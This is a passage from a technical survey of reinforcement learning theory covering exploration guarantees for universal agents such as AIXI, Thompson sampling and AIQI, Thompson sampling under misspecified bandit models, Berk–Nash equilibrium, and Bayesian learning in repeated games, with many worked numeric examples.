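If the hall gave a reward of 0.9 per step, AIXI would stay there, because a door gives only 0.5 on average. A Thompson sampler would go through a door after its first draw, since each hypothesis includes a door that gives more than the hall, and half the time it would lose all future reward. Leike credits the philosopher Toby Ord with the general formulation that in a class with traps, an agent either gets caught in one or is not asymptotically optimal. This is because an asymptotically optimal agent has to try anything that might lead to a better reward, and some of those things are traps.

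Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that first excludes every action that would be disastrous under some hypothesis. This agent would stay in the hall if the reward there is 0.9. But if the hall gives no reward, excluding both doors leaves the agent with no worthwhile option, so it has to consider both again.

### When mistakes are recoverable

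Leike restores a regret guarantee by assuming that the environment lets the agent recover from its mistakes. The definition compares an agent that follows the optimal policy from the start with one that follows an arbitrary policy until time t and then switches to the optimal one. An environment is recoverable if the difference between their expected values at time t goes to zero as t grows, even for the worst arbitrary policy. With the permanent lock, the difference stays at 1, so that environment is not recoverable.

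Whether an environment counts as recoverable also depends on the discounting. Suppose the lock opens after ten steps. With γ = 0.99, ten steps without reward reduce the value by 9.6 percent whenever they occur, so the environment is not recoverable, even though the lock is temporary. If the agent instead gives the reward at time t a weight of e^(−√t)/√t, it looks further ahead over time. The same ten steps then reduce the value by 4.9 percent at step 10,000 and by 0.5 percent at step 1,000,000, and the environment is recoverable.

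Leike proves that any agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret in a recoverable environment if the discount weights are positive and never increase, and the effective horizon grows more slowly than t. The proof needs recoverability because it compares the prospects of the agent and the best policy, which will have reached different situations by time t. The condition on the horizon prevents a single exploration from taking up a fixed share of the agent's lifetime.

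Thompson sampling therefore has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment in its class, under these conditions on discounting. The theorem gives no rate, so the regret per step may take arbitrarily long to become small.

### Exploring for information, and optimism

Tor Lattimore's 2013 agent BayesExp adds deliberate exploration to Bayesian planning. It calculates how much information about the environment it could expect to gain within the effective horizon. If the amount exceeds a threshold that shrinks over time, the agent spends a whole horizon gathering information. Otherwise it takes one step of the Bayes-optimal policy.

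Leike notes that BayesExp explores its hypothesis class completely, so it learns the value even of policies it does not follow. Thompson sampling explores only by following policies that are optimal under some hypothesis. Sunehag and Hutter consider phases of pure exploration irrational. If one option is worth between 0 and 0.3 and another between 0.7 and 0.8, an agent has no reason to investigate the first, even though its value is less certain.

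The optimistic agent follows the most promising hypothesis. In a finite class of deterministic environments, it can fall short of the optimal value by more than a given tolerance only during the last horizon before the data contradict its current hypothesis. With 11 hypotheses, γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of one percent of the maximum value, that is at most about 4,600 steps in total. In a random environment, the data may never strictly contradict a hypothesis, so the agent drops any hypothesis under which the history's probability is less than z times the highest in the class. With 11 hypotheses and z = 0.001, the true one survives with probability at least 0.99.

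| Agent | Assumption about the class | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | Countable, with positive weight on the truth | The expected shortfall goes to zero |
| BayesExp | The same, and the horizon grows more slowly than time | The shortfall averaged over time goes to zero, with probability one |
| Optimistic agent, deterministic class | Finite, contains the truth | Exactly optimal from some time on |
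| Optimistic agent, random environments | Finite, contains the truth | The shortfall eventually stays below any tolerance, with a probability that depends on z |

Sunehag and Hutter also give an optimistic agent that uses a finite set of mixtures. Each mixture must dominate the truth, and at every late enough time, at least one must estimate the best achievable value at or above its true level. For a countable class, their agent starts with finitely many hypotheses and adds more over time, and its error bounds depend on how fast it adds them.

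### AIQI: hypotheses about returns

All these agents have hypotheses about environments. Many practical reinforcement learning algorithms are model-free, meaning they learn directly how much reward to expect from an action. In 2026, Kim and Lee introduced Universal AI with Q-Induction (AIQI), the first model-free agent proven to be near-optimal in general environments.

Each of AIQI's hypotheses is a return-predictor. Given a history and an action, it assigns a probability to each possible return. The return is the discounted reward over the next H steps, rounded down to a multiple of 1/M. AIQI mixes these predictors by Bayes' rule and usually takes the action with the highest expected return. With a small probability τ, it picks an action uniformly at random.

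An agent learns the return of an action only H steps later, so it cannot update on every return immediately. Kim and Lee solve this by using N predictors, where N is at least H. Each predictor inserts returns into the history only once every N steps, and their starting points are staggered so that one is ready at every step.

For Thompson sampling, the grain-of-truth condition depends only on the prior and the environment. For AIQI, the class of predictors must contain the true distribution of returns when AIQI itself acts in that environment. This condition is self-referential because AIQI's behaviour depends on its predictors, so adding the missing return distribution to the class could change both the behaviour and the distribution. Kim and Lee satisfy the condition with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the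 oracle, and sometimes answers at random to avoid contradictions. If the environment's probabilities can be estimated with the oracle's help, so can those of AIQI's policy and returns, and the class of all predictors that can be estimated this way contains the true return distribution.

Under this condition, Kim and Lee prove that for any tolerance ε, a suitably configured AIQI has a shortfall that eventually stays at or below ε with probability one. Thompson sampling's guarantee, by contrast, allows rare large mistakes even at late steps. AIQI's tolerance never reaches zero, however, because AIQI never stops taking random actions. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, their theorem requires a random action at most once in 10,000 steps, predictions of returns over 917 steps, and a spacing N of about 1,300.

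The proof again begins with dominance, which makes the predicted returns converge to the true ones. Because AIQI takes every action with probability at least τ divided by the number of actions, its predictions must also become accurate for short sequences of actions that it would not normally choose. This minimum probability serves the same purpose as the chance of drawing any given hypothesis in the proof for Thompson sampling. Each action is then nearly the best single step given how AIQI will act later, and summing the small losses over many steps bounds the total shortfall. Because it sometimes acts at random, AIQI, like a Thompson sampler, will also eventually press a button that might end all reward.

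AIQI needs to generate its own data. If it learns from a history that another policy produced, its predictors learn that policy's returns, and the action with the highest return under that policy may be poor. Kim and Lee construct a case in which AIQI stays outside the tolerance for this reason, although some policy achieves the optimal value in every environment of the class. AIXI would also achieve the optimal value in this case.

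### The truth in the class, and a million arms to try

The results for Thompson sampling and AIQI are asymptotic. In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, Foster and Rakhlin (2023) study how many interactions an agent needs. In ordinary prediction from examples, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. They show that an agent that has to choose which data to collect generally cannot achieve this logarithmic growth, even when the truth is in its class.

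Suppose a machine has 2²⁰ (1,048,576) arms. One arm always gives a reward of 1, and every other arm always gives 1/2. The agent has one hypothesis for each possible position of the good arm, all with equal weight. The true environment is among the hypotheses, and the natural logarithm of their number is only 13.9. But each failed pull rules out just one hypothesis, so any agent that searches for the good arm needs about 524,000 failed pulls on average and loses about 262,000 units of reward.

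The earlier bound on prediction loss still holds. When the agent finds the good arm, its total log-loss is 13.9 because it correctly expected nearly every pull to fail, but these accurate predictions did not help it find the arm.

This problem can occur even with only two actions per step. Foster and Rakhlin describe a lower bound for such tasks, in which the number of possible action sequences doubles with every step. Twenty steps give 2²⁰ sequences, and only one of them may be good.

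Searching may not be worthwhile. Suppose the machine has one more arm, which the agent knows pays 0.999. AIXI with γ = 0.99 would pull this arm forever and lose 0.001 per pull. A Thompson sampler would search for the arm that pays 1, because under every hypothesis the best arm is the one that pays 1. Even if it drew a new hypothesis after every pull, it would then need about 262 million further pulls to make up the average loss from searching. Leike gives a similar example to show that Thompson sampling can do much worse than the Bayes-optimal policy when judged by the agent's own prior.

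An agent can learn faster if it can learn about many hypotheses from one observation. If the reward of an arm is a weighted sum of d known features, Foster and Rakhlin's regret bound depends on d instead of the number of arms. Sunehag and Hutter get a similar improvement by building environments from laws, each of which predicts part of an observation. If an observation consists of 20 binary features that never change, there are 2²⁰ possible environments but only 40 laws, two for each feature. Observations can then contradict their optimistic agent at most 20 times.

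Thompson sampling does not always exploit such structure. Foster and Rakhlin add 20 code arms to a machine like the one above, one for each binary digit of the good arm's number. A code arm gives a reward of 0 if its digit is 0 and −1 if its digit is 1. Pulling all 20 identifies the good arm and forgoes at most 40 units of reward. But a code arm is never the best arm under any hypothesis, so a Thompson sampler never pulls one and searches the million arms instead. Optimistic agents ignore the code arms for the same reason.

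## A bandit learner whose models are all wrong

The guarantee for Thompson sampling depends on the true environment keeping a positive posterior weight, so that the agent never stops drawing it. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) studies Thompson sampling when the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses. Its main case is a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two arms, where the agent considers two models of the rewards and both are wrong.

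### From belief to action to data

The reward from arm i follows a normal distribution with mean gᵢ and variance 1. Each model has the right variance but its own pair of means, so the model (1, 0) gives arm 1 a mean reward of 1 and arm 2 a mean of 0. The agent draws a new model at every step and pulls the arm with the higher mean in that model.

Suppose the two models disagree about which arm is better. Call them the arm-1 model and the arm-2 model, after the arm that each ranks higher, and let aᵢ and bᵢ be the means they give to arm i. A reward r from arm i changes the log-odds of the arm-1 model against the arm-2 model by ½[(r − bᵢ)² − (r − aᵢ)²]. On average this is

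Δᵢ = (aᵢ − bᵢ) · (gᵢ − (aᵢ + bᵢ)/2).

We call Δᵢ the drift of arm i. It is positive if the true mean gᵢ is closer to aᵢ than to bᵢ, and negative if gᵢ is closer to bᵢ. Data from an arm therefore favour the model that is more accurate about that arm, however wrong it is about the other arm.

If the arm-1 model has weight w, the agent pulls arm 1 with probability w, so the log-odds move on average by

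wΔ₁ + (1 − w)Δ₂.

For a passive predictor, the average movement is the same at every belief, and by Berk's theorem the nearest hypothesis wins. Here the belief determines which arm the agent pulls, and so which data it gets. The average movement can then change sign as the belief changes. Dai and colleagues show that the outcome depends on the signs of the two drifts, and they distinguish three regimes:

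| Regime | Arm-1 model | Arm-2 model | True means | Δ₁ | Δ₂ | Long-run loss per pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confirming | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 2) | +0.5 | −2 | 0 or 1, by chance |
| Uniform dominance | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (1.5, 0.2) | +1 | +1.6 | 0 |
| Self-defeating | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (0.5, 0.4) | −1 | +1.2 | about 0.045 |

If both models rank the same arm higher, the agent pulls only that arm and learns like a passive predictor. It loses nothing if that arm is the better one, but otherwise it loses the full difference between the arms at every pull.

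### Self-confirming models

In the self-confirming example, each model is exactly right about the arm it ranks higher and wrong about the other. Pulling either arm produces evidence for the model that ranks it higher, which leads the agent to pull that arm more often. The two effects balance when the model that ranks arm 1 higher has weight 0.8. That model's log-odds tend to rise above this weight and fall below it.

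Dai and colleagues prove that, with probability one, the agent becomes certain of one of the models. It pulls the better arm if it settles on the arm-2 model, but if it settles on the arm-1 model, it forever earns 1 per pull instead of 2, and its regret grows in proportion to the number of pulls.

Which model the learner settles on depends on the starting belief and on luck in the early rewards. The chance of settling on a given model has no simple formula, but at any belief it equals its average value after one more pull. Solving this equation approximately for equal starting weights gives the arm-1 model a chance of roughly one in four. An appendix to the paper gives a closed formula for the chance, but here it yields 0.8 for every starting belief, which is the balance point and not the chance of settling on arm 1.

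Thompson sampling explores only while the agent is uncertain, and here its uncertainty disappears too soon. Each pull of arm 1 typically multiplies the odds of the arm-2 model by about e^(−0.5). After 40 such pulls from even odds, they are around two in a billion, and they shrink so quickly that the agent may well never try arm 2 again. Adding the true model (1, 2) to the class would prevent this. It makes the same predictions about arm 1 as the model (1, 0), so pulling arm 1 cannot reduce its weight relative to that model, and the agent would eventually draw it and try arm 2.

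### One model that fits better on both arms

Under uniform dominance, both arms produce evidence for the same model. In the example, the true means are 1.5 and 0.2, and the arm-1 model (2, 0) is closer to the true mean than (0, 2) on each arm. Its log-odds rise by at least 1 per pull on average on either arm, so the agent's belief concentrates on it from any starting belief that gives it some weight. If this model starts with a weight of one in a million, the agent at first pulls arm 2 almost every time, but about ten of those pulls bring the odds to roughly even. The agent then pulls arm 1, the better arm, increasingly often, and its regret per pull goes to zero.

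The winning model does not always rank the better arm higher. Suppose the models are (1, 0) and (0, 4), and the true means are 1 and 1.5. The first model is exactly right about arm 1 and closer on arm 2, because 1.5 is nearer to 0 than to 4. It wins, so the agent keeps pulling arm 1 and loses 0.5 per pull forever. Dai and colleagues list zero regret for uniform dominance with two arms, but their more general result makes the regret depend on whether the winning model ranks the best arm highest.

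### Self-defeating models

In the self-defeating example, each model greatly overestimates the arm it ranks higher. The arm-1 model gives arm 1 a mean of 2, and the arm-2 model gives it a mean of 0. The true mean is 0.5, which is closer to 0, so pulling arm 1 produces evidence against the arm-1 model. The agent then pulls arm 2 more often, and those rewards provide evidence against the arm-2 model in the same way.

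Dai and colleagues prove that the weight the agent gives each model never converges, so the agent never settles on either one, but that the probability distribution of this weight does converge. After many pulls, the chance that the weight lies in a given range hardly depends on the agent's starting belief, and that chance is positive for every range between 0 and 1.

The log-odds have no long-run trend, so their average change must be zero. If α is the long-run fraction of pulls that go to arm 1, then −1 × α + 1.2 × (1 − α) = 0, which gives α = 6/11, or about 55 percent. The agent pulls the worse arm about 45 percent of the time and loses 0.1 each time it does. Its average loss is about 0.045 per pull, only slightly below the 0.05 it would lose by choosing arms by coin flip.

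The coin predictor with the hypotheses 1/4 and 3/4 never settled because the two hypotheses tied for best. The self-defeating regime does not require a tie. With the models (2, 0) and (0, 2), it occurs whenever both true means are below 1, and the data then keep pushing the belief back towards the middle instead of leaving it close to certainty. If both means are above 1, the models are self-confirming, and if one is above 1 and the other below, one model dominates.

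Dai and colleagues apply the classification to a firm that sets a price and learns about demand. Suppose the firm believes that its average sales equal an unknown number minus the price, and that this number is either 8 (high demand) or 4 (low demand). The price that maximizes revenue is 4 under the high-demand model and 2 under the low-demand model. In truth, average sales are 9 minus twice the price. At a price of 4 the firm sells 1 unit on average, which is closer to the low-demand prediction of 0 than to the high-demand prediction of 4. At a price of 2 it sells 5 on average, which is closer to the high-demand prediction of 6 than to the low-demand prediction of 2. A firm that uses Thompson sampling therefore keeps switching between the two prices forever. Sales at each price shift its belief toward the other model at the same average rate, so it charges each price half the time and earns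 7 on average, although always charging 2 would earn 10.

In this model, the firm can keep switching prices forever only if it underestimates how strongly sales respond to price. If it overestimates the response, it may settle permanently on one price, possibly the worse one.

### More than two models

With M models, Dai and colleagues fix one as a reference and track the log-odds of each of the other M − 1 models against it. Each model's preferred arm has its own drift, which is now a vector in M − 1 dimensions. On average, the belief moves along the mean of these vectors, weighted by the posterior.

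If no weighted mean of the arrows is zero, the arrows all point at least partly in some common direction. They push the belief that way without limit, and at least one model's weight falls towards zero. If a mixture of all the models gives a mean of zero, the belief has a balance point. When the average movement always has a component back towards that point, all the models keep positive weight and the belief fluctuates among them forever, as in the self-defeating regime. Under a different condition, which also limits the randomness of each step, the belief moves away from the balance point and some models' weights fall towards zero.

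The surviving models then form a smaller problem of the same kind, so the same tests apply. For example, one of three models may disappear while the other two alternate forever. These tests are sufficient conditions and do not settle every case.

If the components of the arrows are independent random numbers, symmetric about zero, the probability that a balance point exists is 2^(1−M), which is 1/2 for two models and 1/512 for ten. Dai and colleagues therefore expect a sampler with many models to discard most of them and end up with one or a few, though the remaining models may not lead to good actions.

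### Berk–Nash equilibrium

In 1991 the economist Yaw Nyarko described a monopolist with a wrong model of demand whose prices cycle for ever. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, developed a general concept that covers this example, and named it after Robert Berk and the game theorist John Nash. For a single agent, a Berk–Nash equilibrium is a probability distribution over actions together with a belief about the models, such that

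1. every action with positive probability maximises expected reward under the belief, and
2. every model with positive weight has the smallest KL divergence from the true data, averaged over the actions with their probabilities.

The definition is circular because the agent's actions determine the data, the data determine which models fit best, and the agent's belief in those models determines its actions. The self-confirming example has one equilibrium in which the agent always pulls arm 1 and is certain of the model (1, 0), and another in which it always pulls arm 2 and is certain of (0, 2). The second condition does not require a model to be right about arms the agent never pulls.

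Esponda and Pouzo's version of the monopolist shows why an equilibrium may need more than one action. The firm charges either 2 or 10. Its average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high price, so it earns an average of 68 at the low price and 20 at the high price. The firm believes average sales are a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The values that fit both prices, a = 42 and b = 4, lie outside these ranges.

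If the firm always charges 2, the best fit is a = 40 and b = 3, which predicts sales of 10 and revenue of 100 at the high price, so the firm wants to switch to 10. If it always charges 10, every best-fitting model predicts revenue of more than 50 at the low price, so it wants to switch to 2. In the only equilibrium, the firm charges 2 with probability 35/36 and 10 with probability 1/36. The best fit is then a = 40 and b = 10/3, which predicts revenue of about 66.7 at either price. The firm is wrong about average sales at both prices, and it loses 48 each time it charges 10 instead of 2.

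In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, an instructor praises or criticises students after a test. The students' results on successive tests are independent, so a student who does very badly on one test usually does better on the next. The instructor overlooks this and attributes the improvement to criticism. In equilibrium the instructor criticises some students who did better than average, and the data keep supporting the mistaken belief.

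Whitmeyer (2026), in *How to Pick a Model if You Must*, derives Berk–Nash equilibrium from eight axioms. One requires that when a correct model competes with an incorrect one, all the weight goes to the correct model. Another requires that extra information makes no difference if every model predicts it the same way. Among rules that always select some action and belief, and that respect limits, only Berk–Nash equilibrium satisfies all eight. This supports KL divergence as the measure of fit, but the axioms do not address whether a learning agent will reach an equilibrium.

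### When learning converges to an equilibrium

Esponda and Pouzo prove that every problem of the kind they study has at least one equilibrium, and that if an agent's behaviour converges, it converges to an equilibrium. For the convergence result, they assume that the agent maximises its immediate reward and that small random changes to the rewards smooth out its choices. The agent may have no chance of converging to some equilibria, whatever its prior, but it can reach any given equilibrium if it is also allowed to make mistakes that become negligible over time.

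*Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) studies when behaviour converges by tracking the fraction of time the agent has spent on each action. It shows that the posterior concentrates on models that fit almost as well as possible given these fractions, whether or not the fractions converge. The fractions therefore approximately determine the belief, the belief determines the next action, and that action slightly changes the fractions. Over long periods, a kind of differential equation describes how the fractions change.

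In one example, an outcome is 1 with probability 3/4 after action 1 and 1/4 after action 2. The agent wrongly believes the probability is the same after both actions, and considers every value from 0 to 1. It earns a reward for choosing action 1 when the outcome is 0, or action 2 when the outcome is 1. Whenever it has chosen action 1 more often, it expects mostly ones and prefers action 2. It never settles on one action, but the fraction of the time it chooses each goes to 1/2, and its belief converges to a probability of 1/2. Esponda and colleagues find the same pattern in some of Nyarko's examples, where the prices keep changing but their frequencies converge.

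The belief converges in this way, under mild conditions, whenever the models lie along a single line, each mix of actions has a single best-fitting model, and only finitely many models can occur in equilibrium. Including all the models in between matters, because if the agent considered only the probabilities 1/4 and 3/4, its models would be self-defeating.

With three actions, even the fractions of time spent on each action may fail to converge. In another example, the data from each action lead the agent to prefer the next one, and the data from the third lead it back to the first. The only equilibrium gives each action a probability of 1/3, but the fractions move away from it and follow a cycle with probability one. Each new choice changes the fractions less than the one before, so the agent stays with each action for longer and longer periods.

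The equilibrium concept only partly describes a Thompson sampler with self-defeating models. With the models (2, 0) and (0, 2) and the true means 0.5 and 0.4, the only equilibrium pulls arm 1 with probability 6/11 and holds a belief of 1/2 in each model. The sampler pulls arm 1 with the same long-run frequency, because in both cases the evidence for the two models has to balance, but its belief never converges to 1/2 or any other value.

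### Classes that are only slightly wrong

Since practical models are never exactly right, one would like the loss to be small when the error is small. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, states a bound of this kind for an agent that learns from recorded data. In each record, someone saw a situation, chose an action and received a reward. The agent picks the function from its class that predicts the rewards with the lowest squared error, then chooses the action with the highest prediction. Its expected reward v satisfies

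v ≥ v\* − 2√(C(ε + ε_approx)).

Here v\* is the best achievable expected reward, and ε is the extra prediction error due to limited data. The misspecification term ε_approx is the mean squared difference between the true average rewards and the best function in the class. C describes how well the data cover the actions, with each action having had a probability of at least 1/C in every situation.

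Suppose the data are unlimited, so that ε is zero, and ε_approx is 0.0001. If two arms appear equally often in the data, C is 2 and the agent loses at most 0.028 per step. If one arm appears only once in 10,000 records, C is 10,000 and the bound is 2, which is uninformative when rewards lie between 0 and 1, because the loss can never exceed 1. The bound has to be this weak because ε_approx is a squared error averaged over the data. An average of 0.0001 can come from an error of 0.01 on every arm, or from an error of 1 on the rare arm alone.

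The bound applies to data that someone else has already collected, not to the regret of an agent that collects its own. But it shows that such an agent needs to keep sampling every arm, which a Thompson sampler does not do. Once it has settled on arm 1 in the self-confirming example, its model has no error on the new data, but the probability that it samples arm 2 goes to zero, so C grows without limit.

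A small error can therefore decide whether the agent ever finds the better arm. Suppose the true means are 1 and 2, and the agent considers (1, 0) and the almost correct model (0.99, 2). Arm 1 gives weak evidence for (1, 0), about 0.00005 nats per pull, while arm 2 gives 2 nats per pull against it. Strictly speaking, the models are self-confirming. If they start with equal weights, the agent soon tries arm 2, and its chance of ending up pulling arm 1 forever is negligible. But if the almost correct model starts with a weight of one in a million, the agent has a chance of roughly nine in ten of never trying arm 2, because the weight usually fades before the agent draws that model. If the model were exactly (1, 2), pulling arm 1 would leave its weight unchanged, and the agent would be certain to try arm 2 eventually, after about a million pulls on average.

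Feedback can also turn a small error into a large one. In Echenique and Li (2025), *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning*, an evaluator slightly overestimates a worker's ability and never revises that estimate. When results are disappointing, the evaluator concludes that the worker's effort achieves little, and so assesses the work less closely. The worker then has less reason to make an effort, and the evaluator needs an even lower estimate of what effort achieves to explain the results. In some equilibria, the evaluator is therefore far wrong about effort even if the error about ability is small. If the evaluator underestimates ability instead, the feedback reduces the error and there is only one equilibrium. Beliefs in this model converge with probability one to a stable equilibrium, meaning one that nearby beliefs move towards. If several equilibria are stable, which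 one the beliefs reach is random.

Some large errors, however, do not make the agent's decisions worse. In Esponda and Pouzo's income tax example, people choose how hard to work under a tax whose rate rises with income, but believe that every extra dollar is taxed at the same rate. If their model also allows for a fixed amount of tax, and the random part of their income is normally distributed, they learn the average rate on an extra dollar near their actual income. Only this rate matters for their decision, so they work the right amount. If their model has no fixed amount, they mistake the average tax rate on their whole income for the rate on an extra dollar, and work too much.

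Jiang's bound does not account for this distinction. In one of his examples, only one action is available, so the agent cannot lose anything, but its model has a squared error of 0.25 and the bound allows a loss of 1.

### Why matching the best hypothesis is not enough

The bound that keeps a mixture's log-loss close to that of the best hypothesis also holds for the bandit learner's reward predictions in all three regimes. In the self-confirming example, an agent locked into arm 1 predicts its rewards perfectly but loses 1 per pull.

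A passive predictor's predictions don't affect its data, so the log-loss of a hypothesis on those data is exactly what the predictor would have lost by following that hypothesis from the start. An agent's actions, however, determine which rewards it observes. An agent that has pulled only arm 1 can calculate how badly the model (0, 2) predicted those rewards, but if it had followed that model, it would have pulled arm 2 and earned 2 each time. To match the reward from acting on the best hypothesis, an agent needs to know what it would have earned by acting on each one, and its own history may not contain that information.

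Some forced exploration would supply the missing data, but it may not correct the belief. Suppose the agent in the self-confirming example must pull arm 2 at least 10 percent of the time. When it is nearly certain of the model (1, 0), it pulls arm 1 nine times for each pull of arm 2. On average, those nine pulls produce 4.5 nats of evidence for the model, and the one pull of arm 2 produces 2 nats against it. The agent can therefore still become certain of the model (1, 0), even though it regularly sees that arm 2 has twice the average reward. Exploration rules this out only if arm 2 gets more than 20 percent of the pulls. If one of the models were exactly right, no arm would produce evidence against it on average, so any fixed rate of exploration would be enough to find it, provided the models differ on some arm.

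Equal amounts of data on both arms do not always help either. With the models (1, 0) and (0, 4) and the true means 1 and 1.5, data from each arm favour (1, 0), which ranks the worse arm higher. An agent could avoid this by ignoring its models and comparing the average reward of each arm. This amounts to allowing every possible pair of means, so the class then includes the truth. However, the agent must sample every arm, which takes few samples with two arms but many with a million.

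## Two learners in a repeated game

In the bandit examples, an analyst could repair a misspecified class by adding the true environment to it. This can fail if the environment contains another learner, which acts on its own beliefs, including beliefs about the first learner. When one learner adds a hypothesis, it may act differently, and the other may then need a new hypothesis too.

Game theorists call the agents players and their policies strategies. For each player, the environment consists of the rules of the game and the other player's strategy.

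### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players show heads or tails at the same time in each round. The matcher gets a reward of 1 if the faces are the same, the mismatcher gets 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0.

Suppose each player predicts the other's next move with certainty and plays the best reply. If the matcher predicts heads, it shows heads. If the mismatcher predicts this, it shows tails, and the matcher's prediction is wrong. If the mismatcher predicts tails instead, it shows heads, so the matcher's prediction is right and the mismatcher's is wrong. Exactly one of the two predictions is wrong in every round.

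The same holds for Bayesian players who care only about the next round, because each plays its best response to the face it considers more likely. If they break ties by a fixed rule, their strategies are deterministic, and the earlier bound on errors applies. A player whose prior gives the other's actual strategy a weight of 1/1024 makes at most ten wrong guesses. Two such players could therefore make at most 20 between them, but exactly one of them guesses wrong in each round, so after 21 rounds they would have made 21. Other positive weights only change the round in which the contradiction appears. So at least one player must give the other's actual strategy a weight of zero, whatever hypothesis classes they use.

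The argument no longer works if the players randomise. If each shows heads with probability 1/2, a player who alone changes strategy still wins half the time, so neither can gain by doing so. This makes the pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium, and it is the only one in matching pennies. Each player can also correctly predict the probabilities of the other's moves.

### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

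*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives a condition under which players who start with different beliefs end up close to an equilibrium. The players repeat the same game forever and see all past actions. Each knows its own payoffs and maximises its expected discounted reward given its beliefs. The key assumption is that each player's prior contains a grain of truth about the strategies the others actually use. The term "grain of truth" arose in this setting.

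Under these assumptions, for any tolerance ε, with probability one, play from some time on closely resembles an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing only its own strategy. The players need not know each other's payoffs or assume that the others are rational.

The first step of the proof is to show that beliefs merge with the truth. Since each prior contains a grain of truth, each player's forecast of the whole future converges to the true probabilities. Each player is then choosing a best reply to an almost correct forecast, but that forecast may still be wrong about how the others would react to a deviation that never happens. Kalai and Lehrer therefore construct a different set of strategies that produces nearly the same play, and in which the others would react as the player expects. These strategies form the approximate equilibrium.

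The theorem depends on the game being repeated infinitely. Sandroni and Werlang show in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'* that the same condition does not imply approximate equilibrium play in games with a long but finite horizon.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is a standard example that satisfies the condition. In each round, a player does better by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Each player considers a class of strategies that cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever. The class contains one such strategy for every t, and one that never defects first. Once either player has defected, every strategy in the class defects forever, so the best reply is to defect forever too. Before that, a player only has to decide when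 to defect first, if ever. The best reply is therefore always in the class, and two such players either cooperate forever or both defect from some round on.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) points out that adding tit-for-tat to this class can put a best reply outside it. Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. A player who has defected may now want to cooperate again, in case the other is playing tit-for-tat and will do the same. No strategy in the enlarged class returns to cooperation while the other player is defecting, so the class no longer contains the best reply. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best replies to beliefs over that class.

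### Nachbar's impossibility theorem

In the trivial solution, each player is certain from the start of the other's equilibrium strategy, so neither learns anything. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) proves that in many repeated games, players with suitably varied beliefs will each choose a strategy that the other was certain they would not play.

In a 1996 draft of that paper, Nachbar gives an example with matching pennies. Each player considers three strategies possible: always heads, always tails, and a fair coin flip in every round. A player who gives all three positive weight can learn to predict any of them, but none of the three is a best reply to such beliefs. From the second round on, the matcher should show whatever the other player showed in the first, since under these beliefs that player either always shows that side or flips a coin. By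 the same reasoning, the mismatcher should show the opposite of the matcher's first move.

If both show heads in the first round, the matcher continues with heads and the mismatcher switches to tails. The matcher has now seen both faces, so the coin flip is the only hypothesis it has left. Under that hypothesis every move is equally good, so it can continue with heads. If it does, it loses every round from then on because the other player keeps showing tails, yet it remains certain that the other player is flipping a fair coin.

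A richer class of hypotheses does not remove the problem. Suppose each player models the other as a coin of unknown bias, with a uniform prior over the bias. Each then predicts by Laplace's rule and plays the best reply, a form of learning called fictitious play. The players' patience does not affect their play, because neither believes that its moves influence the other's. If both show heads whenever they consider the faces equally likely, the matcher shows 3 heads, then 7 tails, 11 heads, 15 tails and so on, each run four longer than the last. By round 1,000 the runs last about 90 rounds, yet both players' predictions stay within 0.03 of 1/2. The overall frequencies match the equilibrium, but neither player is randomizing, and neither player's hypotheses include the other's pattern of runs. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, remarks that it is as though each player were certain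 of being more sophisticated than the other.

The general theorem in that paper concerns two sets of strategies, one for each player, which serve as the strategies the players consider possible. It shows that three conditions cannot hold together:

1. Learnability: whichever strategies from the two sets the players use, each learns to forecast the other's next move accurately, except perhaps in a vanishing fraction of rounds.
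2. Consistency: each player's own set contains a strategy that is as close as desired to a best reply to its beliefs.
3. Diversity: the sets also include simple variants of their members. If one player can use a strategy, the other can use the same strategy with the actions relabelled. For every strategy that randomises, the set contains a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the first gives at least some minimum probability.

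The theorem holds for sufficiently impatient players in any game where neither player has an action that does at least as well as every alternative, whatever the other player does. It holds for players of any patience if a player who knows the probabilities of the opponent's actions can always expect more than any single action guarantees. In matching pennies, such a player can always expect at least 1/2, while any single action guarantees only 0. Rock-paper-scissors and many coordination games also qualify, but the prisoner's dilemma does not, because defecting is always better.

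The proof uses what Nachbar calls an evil twin. For any deterministic strategy s for the matcher, diversity ensures that the mismatcher's set contains a strategy that always plays the opposite of s. If the matcher used s against this twin and learned to predict it, the matcher would expect to lose every round, although flipping a coin would win half of them. So if the matcher can learn to predict the twin, s is not a best reply to its beliefs. Randomising does not help, because a strategy that randomises is a best reply only if the actions it mixes are equally good, so the deterministic variant that diversity provides would also have to be a best reply.

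Sets defined by a limit on complexity, such as all strategies with limited memory or all strategies a computer program can carry out, satisfy the diversity condition. If such a set is learnable, the best reply must be more complex than the limit allows. Raising the limit makes the best reply more complex too.

Norman (2022) argues in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* that learnability is too strong a requirement. Players need only be able to learn optimal play, not every strategy in the set, for play to converge to equilibrium. This weaker requirement is consistent in many of the games to which Nachbar's theorem applies, including coordination games.

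### Payoffs that the other player does not know

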